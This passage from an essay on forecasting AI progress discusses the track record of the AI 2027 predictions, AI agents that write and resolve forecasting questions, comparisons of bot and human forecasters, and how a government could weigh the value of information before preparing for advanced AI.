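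The accuracy of a forecast also seems to depend on its subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews an earlier essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and finds that its technical predictions held up while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027* has a similar record, since its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently not come true. How AI spreads depends heavily on politics, so forecasters may be worst at answering the questions that matter most for diffusion.

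### Software that writes and settles questions

Large sets of questions take a lot of work. Bosse and colleagues found that settling a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with AI's help, so their 1,499 questions would have needed about 325 hours. They had AI agents do nearly all of the work. One agent proposed up to seven rough questions from each of 2,500 texts, such as news articles, and another researched the topic and added precise criteria. More agents then rejected questions that looked vague, trivial or impossible to settle, which left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts.

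Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a fourth judge when they disagreed. Based on a sample that an expert checked, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the models settled about 95% correctly. Human forecasters who reviewed a different sample would have accepted only three quarters of the questions, mostly because they found many of the others trivial.

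In another experiment, an AI forecaster broke each question into smaller ones before answering, which reduced its average squared error from 0.141 to 0.132. This is modest but direct evidence for using small questions.

The set is a limited guide to AGI questions because none of its 12 main topics was AI and its questions ran for three months at most. The Gemini agents also never voted to annul a question, because they tended to trust search results without checking that the criteria allowed the source. A set about AI would need judges willing to annul questions, since tests change versions and companies stop publishing figures.

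AI systems can also forecast the answers. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But the method also needs conditional forecasts that connect the small questions to the large one, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

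### Choosing, replacing and acting

Someone also has to choose what to measure, and the choice can determine how a forecast is graded. Three comparisons of how long a task AI can do gave different results. The AI Futures Project found that these time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of its scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had originally published, which contained an error. Naam compared the scenario with companies' data on real work and found its horizons more than 100 times too long.

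The meaning of the answers can also change. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new model impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one. The cut may have been right, but a forecaster who adjusts the requirement along with the measurements can't say how much each moved the date.

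Sets of questions also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project's scenario had no predictions for the benchmarks the project considered most important, except time horizons, because the others hadn't existed when the project wrote it. Adding new questions keeps a set useful but makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

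Even with a good, current set of questions, a government needs to know what acting costs to decide when to act. Suppose preparing for AI that can do most office work costs $1 billion now and prevents $2 billion of harm if such AI arrives by 2030. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of arrival by then is above 50%. At the forecaster's 40%, the government should wait, with an expected loss of $0.8 billion. If it can first learn the result of the office projects, it prepares after a Yes, which raises the probability to 68%, and waits after a No, which lowers it to 28%. With a 30% chance of a Yes, its expected loss falls to 0.3 × $1 billion + 0.7 × 0.28 × $2 billion, or about $0.69 billion, so learning the result first is worth about $108 million. Learning the test score first is worth nothing, because the government would wait whether the score moved the probability to 41% or to 31%.

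These figures depend on the forecaster's unscored conditional probabilities and on the government being able to wait for the answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask directly how policies would change the outcome, but Alexander warns that an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't isolate a policy's effect. If countries tend to regulate AI when it is advancing quickly, a forecast of faster progress "if governments regulate" could be correct without showing whether regulation speeds AI up. A government can use any reliable sign, whatever causes it, to judge whether AI is close, but to decide what to do about it, the government has to know what its own action would change.
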